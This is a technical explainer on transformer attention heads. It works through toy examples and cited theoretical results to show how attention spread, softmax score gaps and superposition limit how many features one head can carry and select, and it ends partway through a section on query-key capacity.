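# How the Spread of Attention Limits the Number of Features One Attention Head Can Carry

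## What does an attention head compute, and what counts as carrying several features?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Attention heads move information between positions, while the other parts of the network work on one position at a time. The prediction after "the old red car is" can therefore depend on words several places back. Each layer has many heads, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to know what each one does.

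One obstacle is that an attention head often seems to do more than one job. At each position, it has only one set of weights, which determine how much it takes from each position it can attend to. Those weights may concentrate on one position or spread over hundreds, and it isn't obvious whether spreading them lets the head do more jobs or fewer. Answering that requires the head's equation and clear definitions, because researchers use both "superposition" and "sparsity" in more than one sense.

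### From tokens to the head's output

The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in the way most later work does. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. The vector at a position is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added, and a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

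Write x(s) for the residual stream at position s. At a destination position t, one head adds

output(t) = Σ A(t,s) · W_OV · x(s)

where the sum runs over the source positions s, meaning t itself and everything before it. A(t,s) is the attention weight, a single number. W_OV is a matrix that training fixes once, and it is the same for every position and every text.

The weights come from scores, one for each source position:

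score(t,s) = x(t)ᵀ · W_QK · x(s) / √d

A(t,s) = exp(score(t,s)) / Σ exp(score(t,u)), summing over all source positions u

The second line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into non-negative weights that sum to one. The number d is the head's internal dimension. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, explains why the scores are divided by the square root of d. The dot product of two random vectors with d independent components of unit variance has variance d, so without the division the scores would grow with the size of the head.

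Elhage and colleagues call the two halves of a head's computation the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit (W_QK, the product of the head's query and key matrices) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (W_OV, the product of its output and value matrices) determines what information it moves from there. The two are separate enough that if we record every attention pattern in one run of the model and freeze those patterns in a second run, the head becomes a purely linear function of the residual stream. This happens because the head's only nonlinearity is the softmax that produces the patterns.

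A(t,s) multiplies the whole vector W_OV · x(s), so everything the head moves from a given position gets the same weight. It can't move 90% of one property and 10% of another unless the OV matrix already scales them that way for every text. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, reading from a residual stream of 768 dimensions. In these models W_QK and W_OV are 768 by 768 matrices, but each passes through a 64-dimensional bottleneck, so neither can have rank above 64. This limits W_OV to at most 64 independent directions of content and restricts the kinds of match in W_QK that can affect where the head attends.

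(These equations leave out bias terms, layer normalization and the handling of position. Biases fold into the matrices, and normalization mostly amounts to a variable rescaling.)

### Three tokens, worked through

Take the tokens "old", "red", "car", with "car" as the destination. Give the stream five dimensions: one for each of the three words, and two empty ones that the head will fill with "this noun has an age" and "this noun has a colour". Then

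x(old) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), x(red) = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), x(car) = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

Suppose the QK circuit produces scores of 1.10 for "old", 1.79 for "red" and 0 for "car" itself. The exponentials are about 3, 6 and 1, which sum to 10, so the attention weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose also that the OV circuit maps the "old" dimension to the fourth, the "red" dimension to the fifth, and the "car" dimension to nothing. The head's output at "car" is then

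0.3 · (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) + 0.1 · 0 = (0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6)

and the stream at "car" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0.3, 0.6). Later layers can now read off that this car is old and red.

If the score of "old" rises from 1.10 to 2.71 and the other scores stay the same, its exponential goes from 3 to 15, the total goes to 22, and the weights become 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05. The colour signal falls from 0.6 to 0.27 although nothing about "red" changed. The two pieces of content don't interfere in the OV circuit, where each has its own dimension, but more attention to one leaves less for the other because the weights sum to 1.

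In a model with only a single attention layer, we can follow this path from tokens to predictions. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model using skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "A earlier in the text, B now, so predict C". The QK circuit handles the pair (A, B) and the OV circuit handles the pair (A, C). This factoring produces odd errors. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". Skip-trigrams are only an approximate unit because, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, the softmax makes each attention weight depend on every source position, as it did for the weight on "red" above.

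### Measuring how far attention spreads

Real attention patterns range from one-hot, with nearly all the weight on one source position, to diffuse, with substantial weight on many. Two measures of this spread are commonly used.

The first is entropy, H = −Σ A(t,s) · ln A(t,s). Its exponential, exp(H), is an effective number of positions, meaning the number of equally weighted positions that would give the same entropy. The second is the inverse of the sum of squared weights, 1 / Σ A(t,s)², which also counts effective positions but is less sensitive to small weights.

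| Attention pattern | H | exp(H) | 1 / sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even over two positions | 0.69 | 2 | 2 |
| Even over ten positions | 2.30 | 10 | 10 |
| "old red car" (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.90 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 on one position, 0.1 spread evenly over 100 others | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The two measures agree exactly on even patterns. They differ in the last row, where a long thin tail raises exp(H) from the one-hot value of 1 to 2.2 but raises the other measure only to 1.2. Which is better depends on whether the tail contributes meaningfully to the head's output, and we can't tell that from the weights alone. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) treats the two as complementary and reports both, dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of positions so that texts of different lengths are comparable.

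Both measures can mislead in a trained model, mostly because of the first token. Many heads put a lot of weight on it when no other token matches, and the vector they get from it is small. In the language model LLaMA-8B, *Contribution Weights* (2026) found an average attention entropy of 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it. If those figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 3 and 14 effective positions. A head that looks concentrated may therefore have much of its weight on the first token and the rest spread widely.

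As a remedy, Elhage and colleagues suggest value-weighted attention, which scales each weight by the size of the vector the head moves from that position. When the first token is already excluded, this scaling barely lowers the entropy, which *Contribution Weights* reports as 2.58 instead of 2.61. The entropy drops further, to 2.27, on a measure that also accounts for how well each moved vector lines up with the head's total output.

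How widely a head spreads its attention is also separate from how far back it attends. A head can average over ten neighbouring tokens or put all its weight on a single token a thousand places back. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) checked this distinction in language models trained on reasoning tasks, repeating its analysis on only the first 512 tokens of each response and on only the 256 largest weights. Entropy was consistently related to how many positions the model drew on, and less strongly related to how far away they were.

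### Features, interference and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this noun has a colour". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find and work with three candidates. In practice most researchers assume that each feature has a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is a sum

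h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … 

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and wᵢ is its direction, here of length one. To read feature i back, take the dot product of h with wᵢ. The result is fᵢ plus the sum of fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) over all the other features j. That second part is interference: signal from other features that leaks into the readout because their directions overlap. If the directions are orthogonal, it is zero.

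A space of m dimensions has room for only m orthogonal directions. In superposition, a network represents more than m features in that space, so some of them interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also requires that a single decoder be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition.

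Their smallest example has two on-off features in one dimension, stored as h = f₁ − f₂. A simple readout treats a positive h as feature 1 being on and a negative h as feature 2 being on. It fails only when both are on and cancel. If each is on independently for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand, and the readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

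The gap between 99% and 50% matters for heads because a head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed, so it cannot remove interference from the information it moves. Some later nonlinear part of the network has to do that.

Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on interference. For d unit-length directions in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between distinct directions sum to at least d(d − m)/m. For 128 features in a 64-dimensional head, the bound is 128, or 1 per feature on average. If all 128 features were on together with random signs, the typical interference would be as large as the signal. If each is on only 1% of the time, the mean squared interference can drop to 0.01, which is low enough to make superposition practical.

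That rarity is one of two unrelated things called "sparsity". A feature is sparse if it is zero on most inputs, while an attention pattern is sparse if most of its weights are near zero, that is, if it is close to one-hot. Either can occur without the other. A head that always attends to the previous token has the sparsest possible pattern, but it may be moving a property that every token has, such as whether it begins with a space. A head that averages evenly over a hundred positions does not have sparse weights, but the feature it averages may appear only once in ten thousand tokens. The arithmetic above concerns sparse features, and we can't yet conclude anything from it about sparse attention.

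Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, hoping that the directions match the model's own features. They are the standard tool for separating features in superposition. But the interpretable features they find are poor evidence of superposition, since dictionary methods can also find such features where there is none (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

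### Why several jobs need not mean superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties, and a head is polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs. Polysemanticity alone does not imply superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with an example of two neurons and two features. If each feature starts with its own neuron and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still orthogonal, so the two features fit in two dimensions without interference.

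A head has even more room to carry several features than a single neuron, because a neuron's output is one number while a head is a channel with, say, 64 dimensions. The head in the "old red car" example is polysemantic by any ordinary standard, since it moves both age and colour, but the two features never mix. A real head could carry dozens of features this way before it ran out of orthogonal directions.

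Head 9.6 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, may carry several features. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the head's weight matrices into singular directions, which are axes that are orthogonal by construction. One axis separated people's names from action words like "went" and "gave". Another responded strongly to names wherever they stood, and a third to the first token of the text. The paper describes these computations as "superposed", but functions on orthogonal axes are not in superposition in the strict sense. It also lists the causal role of each direction among its open problems, so it isn't settled that the model uses each axis as a separate function.

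*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) adds the constraint that several features can line up with a head's singular directions only if the features are nearly orthogonal. The paper finds signs of such alignment in toy models, GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which is some reason to think that heads often have separate axes for the features they handle.

To show superposition inside a head, one must count more recoverable features than the head has dimensions, or at least measure the overlap between their directions. Finding overlapping features in the residual stream that the head reads is not enough. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the stream may well hold features in superposition, which makes it hard to isolate what a head passes along, but superposition in the stream could exist even if the head picked out a single feature.

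### Three claims that are easy to run together

"This head does several things" can mean that it does different jobs on different inputs. It might copy a name in one text and close a bracket in another, doing only one job at a time. If the head's behaviour across many texts falls into unrelated groups, that is evidence for this. Such a head doesn't need diffuse attention, since it could put all its attention on one token every time.

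A stronger claim is that the head does several jobs at the same destination at once, as the toy head does when it writes both age and colour to "car". If the jobs need content from different positions, they have to split the weight of a single attention pattern. *Attention Is All You Need* gives this as the reason for having many heads, which let the model attend to different kinds of information at different positions: "With a single attention head, averaging inhibits this." Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar problem on the QK side. They don't keep two separate similarity maps inside one head in their experiments, because they expect a single softmax would blend them into incompatible patterns.

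Papers do not always distinguish between a head that does different jobs on different inputs and a head that performs several functions at one destination. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work by Janiak and colleagues as showing that a head in a four-layer transformer "simultaneously serves multiple functions depending on context". If the function depends on the context, that is evidence for the first case but doesn't show the second.

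The remaining claim is that several heads in a layer may share one job. It leads to a hypothesis that interpretability researchers call attention superposition. An attentional feature here is a rule for where to attend paired with a rule for what to move. The hypothesis is that a layer implements more attentional features than it has heads by spreading them over combinations of heads. The scarce resource is then the number of heads (or of separate attention patterns), rather than the number of dimensions as in ordinary superposition.

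Heads that share a job aren't necessarily in superposition, because two heads could split one job between them and do nothing else, which would be wasteful. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposed a language model's trained attention weights into subcomponents and found that none of the query or key subcomponents sat in a single head. Most had nonzero weight in every head of the layer. The paper calls this weak evidence for computation across heads, which seems right, because a nonzero weight means only that a head could contribute to a job. Finding out whether it does requires intervening on that head.

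## What changes when a head attends to many positions instead of one?

When a head puts all its weight on one source position s, the sum in its equation reduces to a single term and the output is W_OV · x(s). Such a head can carry more than one feature, because x(s) holds everything that earlier layers have written at that position, and W_OV can move as much of it as its rank allows.

### One position, many features

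In models slightly larger than the ones they analyzed in detail, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model pick pronouns and conjugate verbs. Such a head moves three properties of a word together, and it could do so with all its attention on that word.

The rank of W_OV limits how many features a head can move from a single word without interference. A head with 64 dimensions can move at most 64. Elhage and colleagues say that a head usually has between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the stream, so W_OV discards roughly nine tenths or more of the dimensions it reads from.

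A head can also carry more features than its rank, but the features then interfere with each other. Copying heads, which raise the probability of whichever token they attend to, seem to do this. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads appear to be largely copying heads. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and that many directions can't all be orthogonal in 64 dimensions. Copying still works because a position holds exactly one token, so all the other token features are off. Copying a token also slightly raises the probability of similar tokens. Overlapping directions would produce this effect, though it may also be useful in itself.

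### Averaging over several positions

Now suppose the head spreads its attention evenly over k positions, giving each a weight of 1/k. Suppose also that each position holds s active features of strength 1, and that W_OV maps every feature to its own random unit vector in a space of d dimensions, where d is the size of the head. The output is then a sum of ks feature vectors, each scaled by 1/k.

When a later layer reads one feature back, the feature itself contributes 1/k. Each of the other ks − 1 features contributes 1/k times the dot product of two random unit vectors, which is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√d. Independent errors add in squares, so the total interference is about (1/k) · √((ks − 1)/d). Dividing the signal by the interference gives

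signal / interference = √(d / (ks − 1))

The table below is for a head with 64 dimensions and one active feature per position. The last column gives the chance that a later layer wrongly detects an absent feature, assuming the layer treats a feature as present when its readout exceeds half the expected signal.

| Positions averaged | Signal | Interference | Ratio | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
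| 2 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 8 | about 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 4 | about 4% |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 2 | about 17% |

A layer that checks for 1,000 absent features would therefore make about 2 mistakes when the head averages over two positions and about 170 when it averages over seventeen.

This illustration assumes random and independent directions, equal strengths, exactly equal weights, and features that each occur at only one of the k positions. It does not describe any real head, and trained models can violate all of these assumptions.

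In the formula, k and s appear only as a product, so seventeen positions with one active feature each give the same ratio as one position with seventeen active features. Spreading attention therefore causes interference only by bringing more active features into the same d dimensions. If the head moves no more than d features in total and gives them orthogonal directions, it can average over any number of positions without interference.

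If a feature is present at m of the positions, its signal is m/k and the ratio rises to m · √(d / (ks − m)). With seventeen positions and one feature at each, the ratio is about 21 when eight positions share the feature we want, compared with 2 when only one has it. Averaging therefore works well for properties that many words share, such as the language or topic of a passage, and poorly for a fact that only one word carries.

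When the weights are uneven, the interference on a feature at position a is √((s · ΣA² − A(a)²) / d), where ΣA² is the sum of the squared weights. This suggests that the inverse sum of squares is a better measure of spread than entropy for this purpose. For example, in the pattern with 0.9 on one position and 0.1 spread over 100 others, with one feature per position and 64 dimensions, the long tail adds interference of only 0.00125 to a signal of 0.9, because a hundred small random errors mostly cancel. If the vectors in the tail all pointed the same way, the errors would not cancel, and the tail could add interference of up to 0.1.

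Dilution shrinks each signal to 1/k of its size, but the ratio of signal to interference stays the same because the interference shrinks by the same factor. The signal does become smaller relative to the rest of the residual stream, since the destination's own embedding and the outputs of other heads stay the same size when this head spreads its attention. If they add a random error of typical size 0.1 to the readout, the three ratios in the table fall from 8, 4 and 2 to about 4.2, 1.8 and 0.6. Training could enlarge W_OV to compensate, but W_OV is the same for every text, so a scale that is right for two positions is too small for seventeen.

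### Losing track of positions

Averaging also discards information about where each feature came from. Suppose that each word's vector contains only the word's identity. A head that averages evenly over the two colours and the two nouns then produces the same output for "a red car and a blue house" as for "a blue car and a red house", because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Adding a position signal to each word's vector isn't enough to fix this. The average would then contain red, blue and both positions, but it wouldn't show which colour was at which position. The model has to combine the features before the head averages the vectors. For instance, an earlier head could copy "red" into the vector for "car", and the next layer could turn the pair into a single feature for red cars. This requires more directions, since there are many more combinations of colour and noun than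 there are colours and nouns.

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) gives a construction that uses a separate coordinate for each position the head attends to. The task is to decide whether the number at the destination and any two nearby numbers in the sequence add up to a multiple of some M. The head must attend to a window of 2K + 1 positions. Before it does, a network at each position writes that position's number into one of 2K + 1 coordinates, so that no two positions in the window share a coordinate. The head then averages evenly over the window. The average contains every number in the window, scaled down, so a later network can test every triple.

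A head with diffuse attention can carry many items at once and keep them separate. The dimension in this construction grows in proportion to K log N, where N is the length of the sequence, so each extra position in the window requires more dimensions. The items must be separated before the head averages them, because W_OV acts the same way on every position.

### Two jobs that want different positions

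Suppose a head has two jobs at the same destination. One job needs content from position a, which a matrix M₁ would extract, and the other needs content from position b, which M₂ would extract. The best output would be M₁x(a) + M₂x(b). But a single head has only one OV circuit, so W_OV must be M₁ + M₂, and it has only one pattern, so it must attend to both positions. With half the weight on each, it produces

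½ · [M₁x(a) + M₂x(b)] + ½ · [M₁x(b) + M₂x(a)]

The first bracket contains the intended output of the two jobs. The second is equally strong and contains each job's kind of content, but taken from the other job's position.

Suppose a text mentions a small red box and a large blue bag. Earlier layers have gathered the colour and size of each object into the vector for its noun, using one axis for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for size (+1 for large, −1 for small), so the box is (+1, −1) and the bag is (−1, +1). At some later word, the head should output the colour of the box and the size of the bag, which is (+1, +1). If it attends equally to both nouns, it outputs (0, 0). If it attends only to the box, it outputs (+1, −1), which has the right colour but the wrong size.

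Giving red, blue, large and small their own orthogonal directions would prevent the cancellation, but the output would then contain all four in equal amounts, and a later layer still couldn't tell which colour belonged to the box. The shared pattern is therefore a different problem from interference. Interference falls as the head gets more dimensions, but the unwanted terms here stay at full size unless the model uses those dimensions to mark each feature with the object it belongs to. Two heads with one-hot attention would avoid the problem, because each could have its own OV circuit.

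Sharing a pattern did no harm in the "old red car" example because the vector for "old" had no colour in it and the vector for "red" had no age, so the second bracket was zero. Sharing is also safe when both positions hold the same value, or when the unwanted content lands in directions that no later layer reads at that destination. Sharing gives wrong output when both positions hold both kinds of content with different values and a later layer uses them.

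If the head does the two jobs at different destinations, it can put all its attention weight on a for the first job and all of it on b for the second. This solves only part of the problem, because W_OV is still M₁ + M₂. Whenever the head does its first job, it also outputs M₂x(a), which a later layer has to ignore.

Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, prove that a single head needs exponentially more dimension or precision than two heads to let linear readouts perform a task as simple as finding both the smallest and the largest number in a list.

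### How score gaps set the spread

A head needs particular scores to attend equally to two positions. The table below starts with a context of ten tokens in which two positions score higher than the other eight, which all have the same score. In the last two rows, the gap between the higher and lower scores stays at 6 while the context gets longer.

| Context length | Gap above the rest | Weights on the two positions | Weight elsewhere |
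| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 and 6 | 0.495 and 0.495 | 1% |
| 10 | 2 and 2 | 0.32 and 0.32 | 35% |
| 10 | 6 and 5 | 0.72 and 0.27 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 6 and 6 | 0.22 and 0.22 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 6 and 6 | 0.04 and 0.04 | 93% |

In the first row, each of the two positions has a score of 6 and an exponential of about 403, while the other eight have exponentials of 1. The total is about 815, and 403/815 is 0.495. Lowering both scores to 2 reduces their exponentials to about 7.4 each and the total to 22.8.

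The third row shows that a small difference in scores can make an even split uneven. A difference of one point makes one weight 2.7 times the other, regardless of what the remaining tokens score. The weights stay within a 55 to 45 split only if the scores differ by no more than 0.2. In the random-direction illustration with 64 dimensions, an even split gives each position's feature a signal-to-interference ratio of about 8. With weights of 0.72 and 0.27, the ratio rises to about 22 for the position with more weight and falls to about 3 for the other.

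Larger score differences push the head to one-hot attention. According to *SSA* (2025), this is one reason models can fail to learn from examples in their prompt when the inputs differ from the training data. An input with an unusually large magnitude can raise one token's score so far above the rest that softmax gives that token nearly all the weight, whether or not it matters to the task. A head that normally splits its attention between two positions may then attend almost entirely to one.

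In the second row, if the other eight positions hold features in random directions, their interference lowers the ratio only from 8 to about 7.5, a small drop given how much weight they receive. The main effect is that each signal weakens from 0.495 to 0.32.

### Choosing which positions to average

A head that averages over several positions also has to be able to pick them out. Sanford and colleagues worked out what this takes, using a task they call q-sparse averaging. The input is a sequence of N items. Item i carries a data vector z(i), of length at most 1, and a list of q positions. The correct output at item i is the average of the data vectors at the listed positions:

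output(i) = (1/q) · Σ z(j), summing over the positions j on item i's list

Each item has its own list, which can include any positions. A head solves the task by putting a weight of 1/q on each listed position and almost no weight on the rest.

They prove that one head can do this to any chosen accuracy if its dimension is at least a constant times d′ + q log N, where d′ is the dimension of the data vectors. The numbers inside the head need only modest precision. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a head of dimension m that uses p bits for each number. For large enough q, if mp is below a constant times q, no layer with a single such head gets within 1/(2q) of the right average on every input, however powerful the networks before and after the head are. The size of the head therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of positions it picks out, but barely with the length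 of the sequence.

The construction gives each position a fixed key, a unit vector whose entries all have the same size and random signs. Given enough dimensions, every possible list of positions has a query whose dot product is 1 with each listed key and at most ½ with every other key. This step comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The network before the head then multiplies the query by 2 ln(4N/ε), where ε is the acceptable error, so the listed positions score at least ln(4N/ε) above the rest. Each unlisted position gets at most ε/(4N) times the weight of a listed one, and all the unlisted positions together get less than ε/4 times that weight. For 10,000 positions and an error of 0.1, the gap has to be about 12.9. The two tied positions in the table above would need a gap of about 13.1 to keep their weights of 0.495 in a context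 of 10,000 tokens.

Geometrically, the keys are the corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each list corresponds to the corners of one face. The query points straight out from that face, so those corners get equal scores and all the others get lower ones. With unlimited precision, one can place the corners so that any q of them form a face in only 2q dimensions, however many corners there are, so the log N term disappears.

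For the lower bound, Sanford and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a string of q bits. A classical theorem shows that they must exchange at least q bits to be certain whether both strings have a 1 in the same place. Alice turns her string into a list of q positions. Bob turns his into data vectors of +1 and −1, chosen so that the average over Alice's list is exactly −1 if the strings have no 1 in common, and at least −1 + 2/q if they do. If a head could compute that average accurately, Alice would only need to send Bob her query vector, which takes m numbers of p bits each. So mp can't be much smaller than q, which means the query needs enough bits to hold the whole list.

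This bound limits the choice of positions, not how many features can survive in the average. A head that averages over every position needs no dimensions for its scores, because it can give every position a score of zero. The bound applies only when the head must be able to pick any list of positions at any destination. Overlap among embeddings makes this selection even harder, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) shows that splitting a fixed budget over more heads reduces the resulting interference.

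Other architectures need far more resources for the same averaging task. Sanford and colleagues prove that a fully connected network needs a first layer at least Nd′/2 wide, and that a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, needs about N/2 bits of memory. Both bounds are for the worst possible input, but *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) extends the bound for fully connected networks to average error over a distribution of inputs. When Sanford and colleagues trained a head on a small version of the task, with sequences of 20 items and lists of three, its attention pattern came to resemble the one in their construction.

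### Longer contexts flatten the pattern

The need for a gap that grows with ln N raises a problem, because a trained model can't widen its score gaps forever. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that every softmax head that attends over its whole context must eventually spread its attention out. The proof is short. Suppose that all n scores lie between a lowest value and a highest value, and call the difference δ. The exponential of any score is at most e^highest, and the sum of all the exponentials is at least n · e^lowest. Dividing one by the other gives

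A(t,s) ≤ e^δ / n

If δ stays within a fixed limit while n grows, every weight goes to zero. This happens in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, because each layer is a continuous function and each attention output is an average, which together keep every vector in the model within a bounded region however long the text is.

When this starts to matter depends on δ, the spread of a head's scores. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the spread in every head. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. A head with a spread of 5.7 can't put more than about 7% of its weight on any one token in a file of that length. But the largest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, which would allow a head to put half its weight on one token in a context of about 2.6 million tokens. The largest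 in the 7-billion model was 32.7, which makes the bound irrelevant for any realistic text. The theorem covers every such head, but in practice it limits only those with modest spreads.

They also trained a small model with a single head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of its properties. They then gave it larger sets with values from the same distribution.

| Items in the set | Accuracy |
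| --- | --- |
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

Spreading causes only part of this decline. In a larger set, more items are close to the maximum, so the wrong one is more likely to get the top score. Forcing the head to put all its weight on the top-scoring item would therefore hurt accuracy. Their remedy sharpens the softmax by an amount that depends on the entropy of the attention pattern. It raised accuracy to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384, but they describe it as an ad hoc fix to which the theorem still applies. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, report a similar decline in GPT-2, where attention often approached a uniform pattern as the number of selected tokens grew.

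Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what happens to the content in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a question, then output the code number of the document that answers the question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000, the largest of which held about a million tokens. In the tests, they split the output of one attention layer into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from everything else.

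| Documents | Size of the layer's output | Right document's part, relative to the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 47.5 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 45.4 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.0 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 36.9 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 30.3 | 0.01 |

The model's accuracy on one standard set of search questions fell from 95.8% to 0.2% over the same range. The layer's output vector shrank by only about 36%, but its content changed almost entirely.

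The unwanted part of the trained model's output stayed large, whereas in the random-direction illustration the unwanted vectors mostly cancel, and an average over thousands of them would be tiny. Either a few wrong documents took most of the weight, or the vectors from many documents pointed in similar directions. We can't determine which from the sizes alone. In either case, a calculation that assumes random directions and an even spread probably underestimates the unwanted part in long contexts.

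Besides dilution, the attention scores themselves became less accurate as the number of documents grew. With 2,500 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads gave the right document the highest score for 51% of the questions. With 10,000 documents, this fell to 8%. So at intermediate sizes, some heads still scored the right document highest, but the layer's output no longer reflected it. At the largest size, the scores mostly failed to pick out the right document at all. The evidence comes from two small models, which both showed this pattern.

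One common remedy multiplies all the scores by s · ln N, where N is the number of competing items and s is a trainable constant. If the right item scores Δ above a typical competitor, its weight becomes roughly 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ)), which does not fall towards zero as N grows if sΔ is at least 1. In Gollapudi and colleagues' model, this raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to roughly 17%, but the right document still received only 0.019 of the layer's attention, up from 0.0018. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 18.8%, when an earlier layer kept only the 256 most promising documents for the later layers to attend to. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) takes a related approach and replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero.

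The right factor depends on how the scores are arranged, and it isn't always ln N. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count how many competitors lie within each distance t of the top score. This count, N(t), includes the top position itself. The critical multiplier is the largest value of ln N(t) / t. If the multiplier is well below this value, softmax can't separate the top position from its nearest competitors, and if it is well above, attention collapses onto one position. When all n − 1 competitors lie at the same distance Δ, the critical value is ln n / Δ, which recovers the logarithmic rule.

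Their experiments support this. For Alibaba's language model Qwen-7B-Chat, on texts longer than its training length, the best multiplier grew roughly as a power of the logarithm of the length, with an exponent between 2 and 2.5. When they let a small GPT-2-sized model learn its own multipliers, the exponent was 0.4 to 0.5. *SharpDraft* (2026) likewise separates the number of positions from the contrast between the top scores and the others, and scales the scores so that the top positions keep a fixed share of the attention.

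Sharpening a head's attention by multiplying all its scores stops attention leaking to irrelevant tokens. But if the head does two jobs by splitting its attention between two positions, sharpening also magnifies any difference between them. For example, doubling every score turns weights of 0.72 and 0.27 into 0.88 and 0.12. Sharpening preserves the split only when the two scores are exactly equal, because multiplying them by the same number keeps them equal.

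## How many different matches can determine where one head attends?

Sharpening a head's attention helps only if the right positions already have the highest scores. The same matrix, W_QK, produces those scores for every text. In one text it may have to match a pronoun with a name, and in another a closing bracket with an opening one. As W_QK holds more matches, a wrong position is more likely to score highly by accident.

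In *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) study how many pairs of features a head can check for before errors make its scores unreliable. Each pair, which they call a skip feature-bigram, consists of a query feature at the destination and a key feature at the source. Features are either on or off, and most are off at any given position. The head is given a list of these pairs, and its score for a destination and a source should equal the number of listed pairs with both features on, to within a small error.

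### One pair, then sixty-four

Suppose the list has a single pair, "pronoun" at the destination and "person's name" at the source, and call their directions q and k. Both have length one. Set W_QK = q · kᵀ. Leaving out the division by √d, which W_QK can absorb, the score is

x(t)ᵀ · q · kᵀ · x(s) = (x(t) · q) × (x(s) · k)

If all features are orthogonal, the first factor is 1 when the destination is a pronoun and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when the source is a name and 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only when both conditions hold. This W_QK has rank 1 because it depends on one direction at the destination and one at the source.

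For a longer list, we add one such matrix for each pair. The rank of W_QK can't exceed the dimension of the head, so a head with 64 dimensions can hold up to 64 unrelated pairs this way. The count is then exact, no matter how many features are present at once.

Pairs that share features can require less rank. For example, the matrix (q₁ + q₂)(k₁ + k₂)ᵀ has rank 1 but covers all four combinations of two query features with two key features.

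### Thousands of pairs, with errors

When the residual stream holds more features than its 768 dimensions, their directions overlap. The construction treats these directions as random unit vectors, and the dot product of any two has a typical size of 1/√768, or about 0.036.

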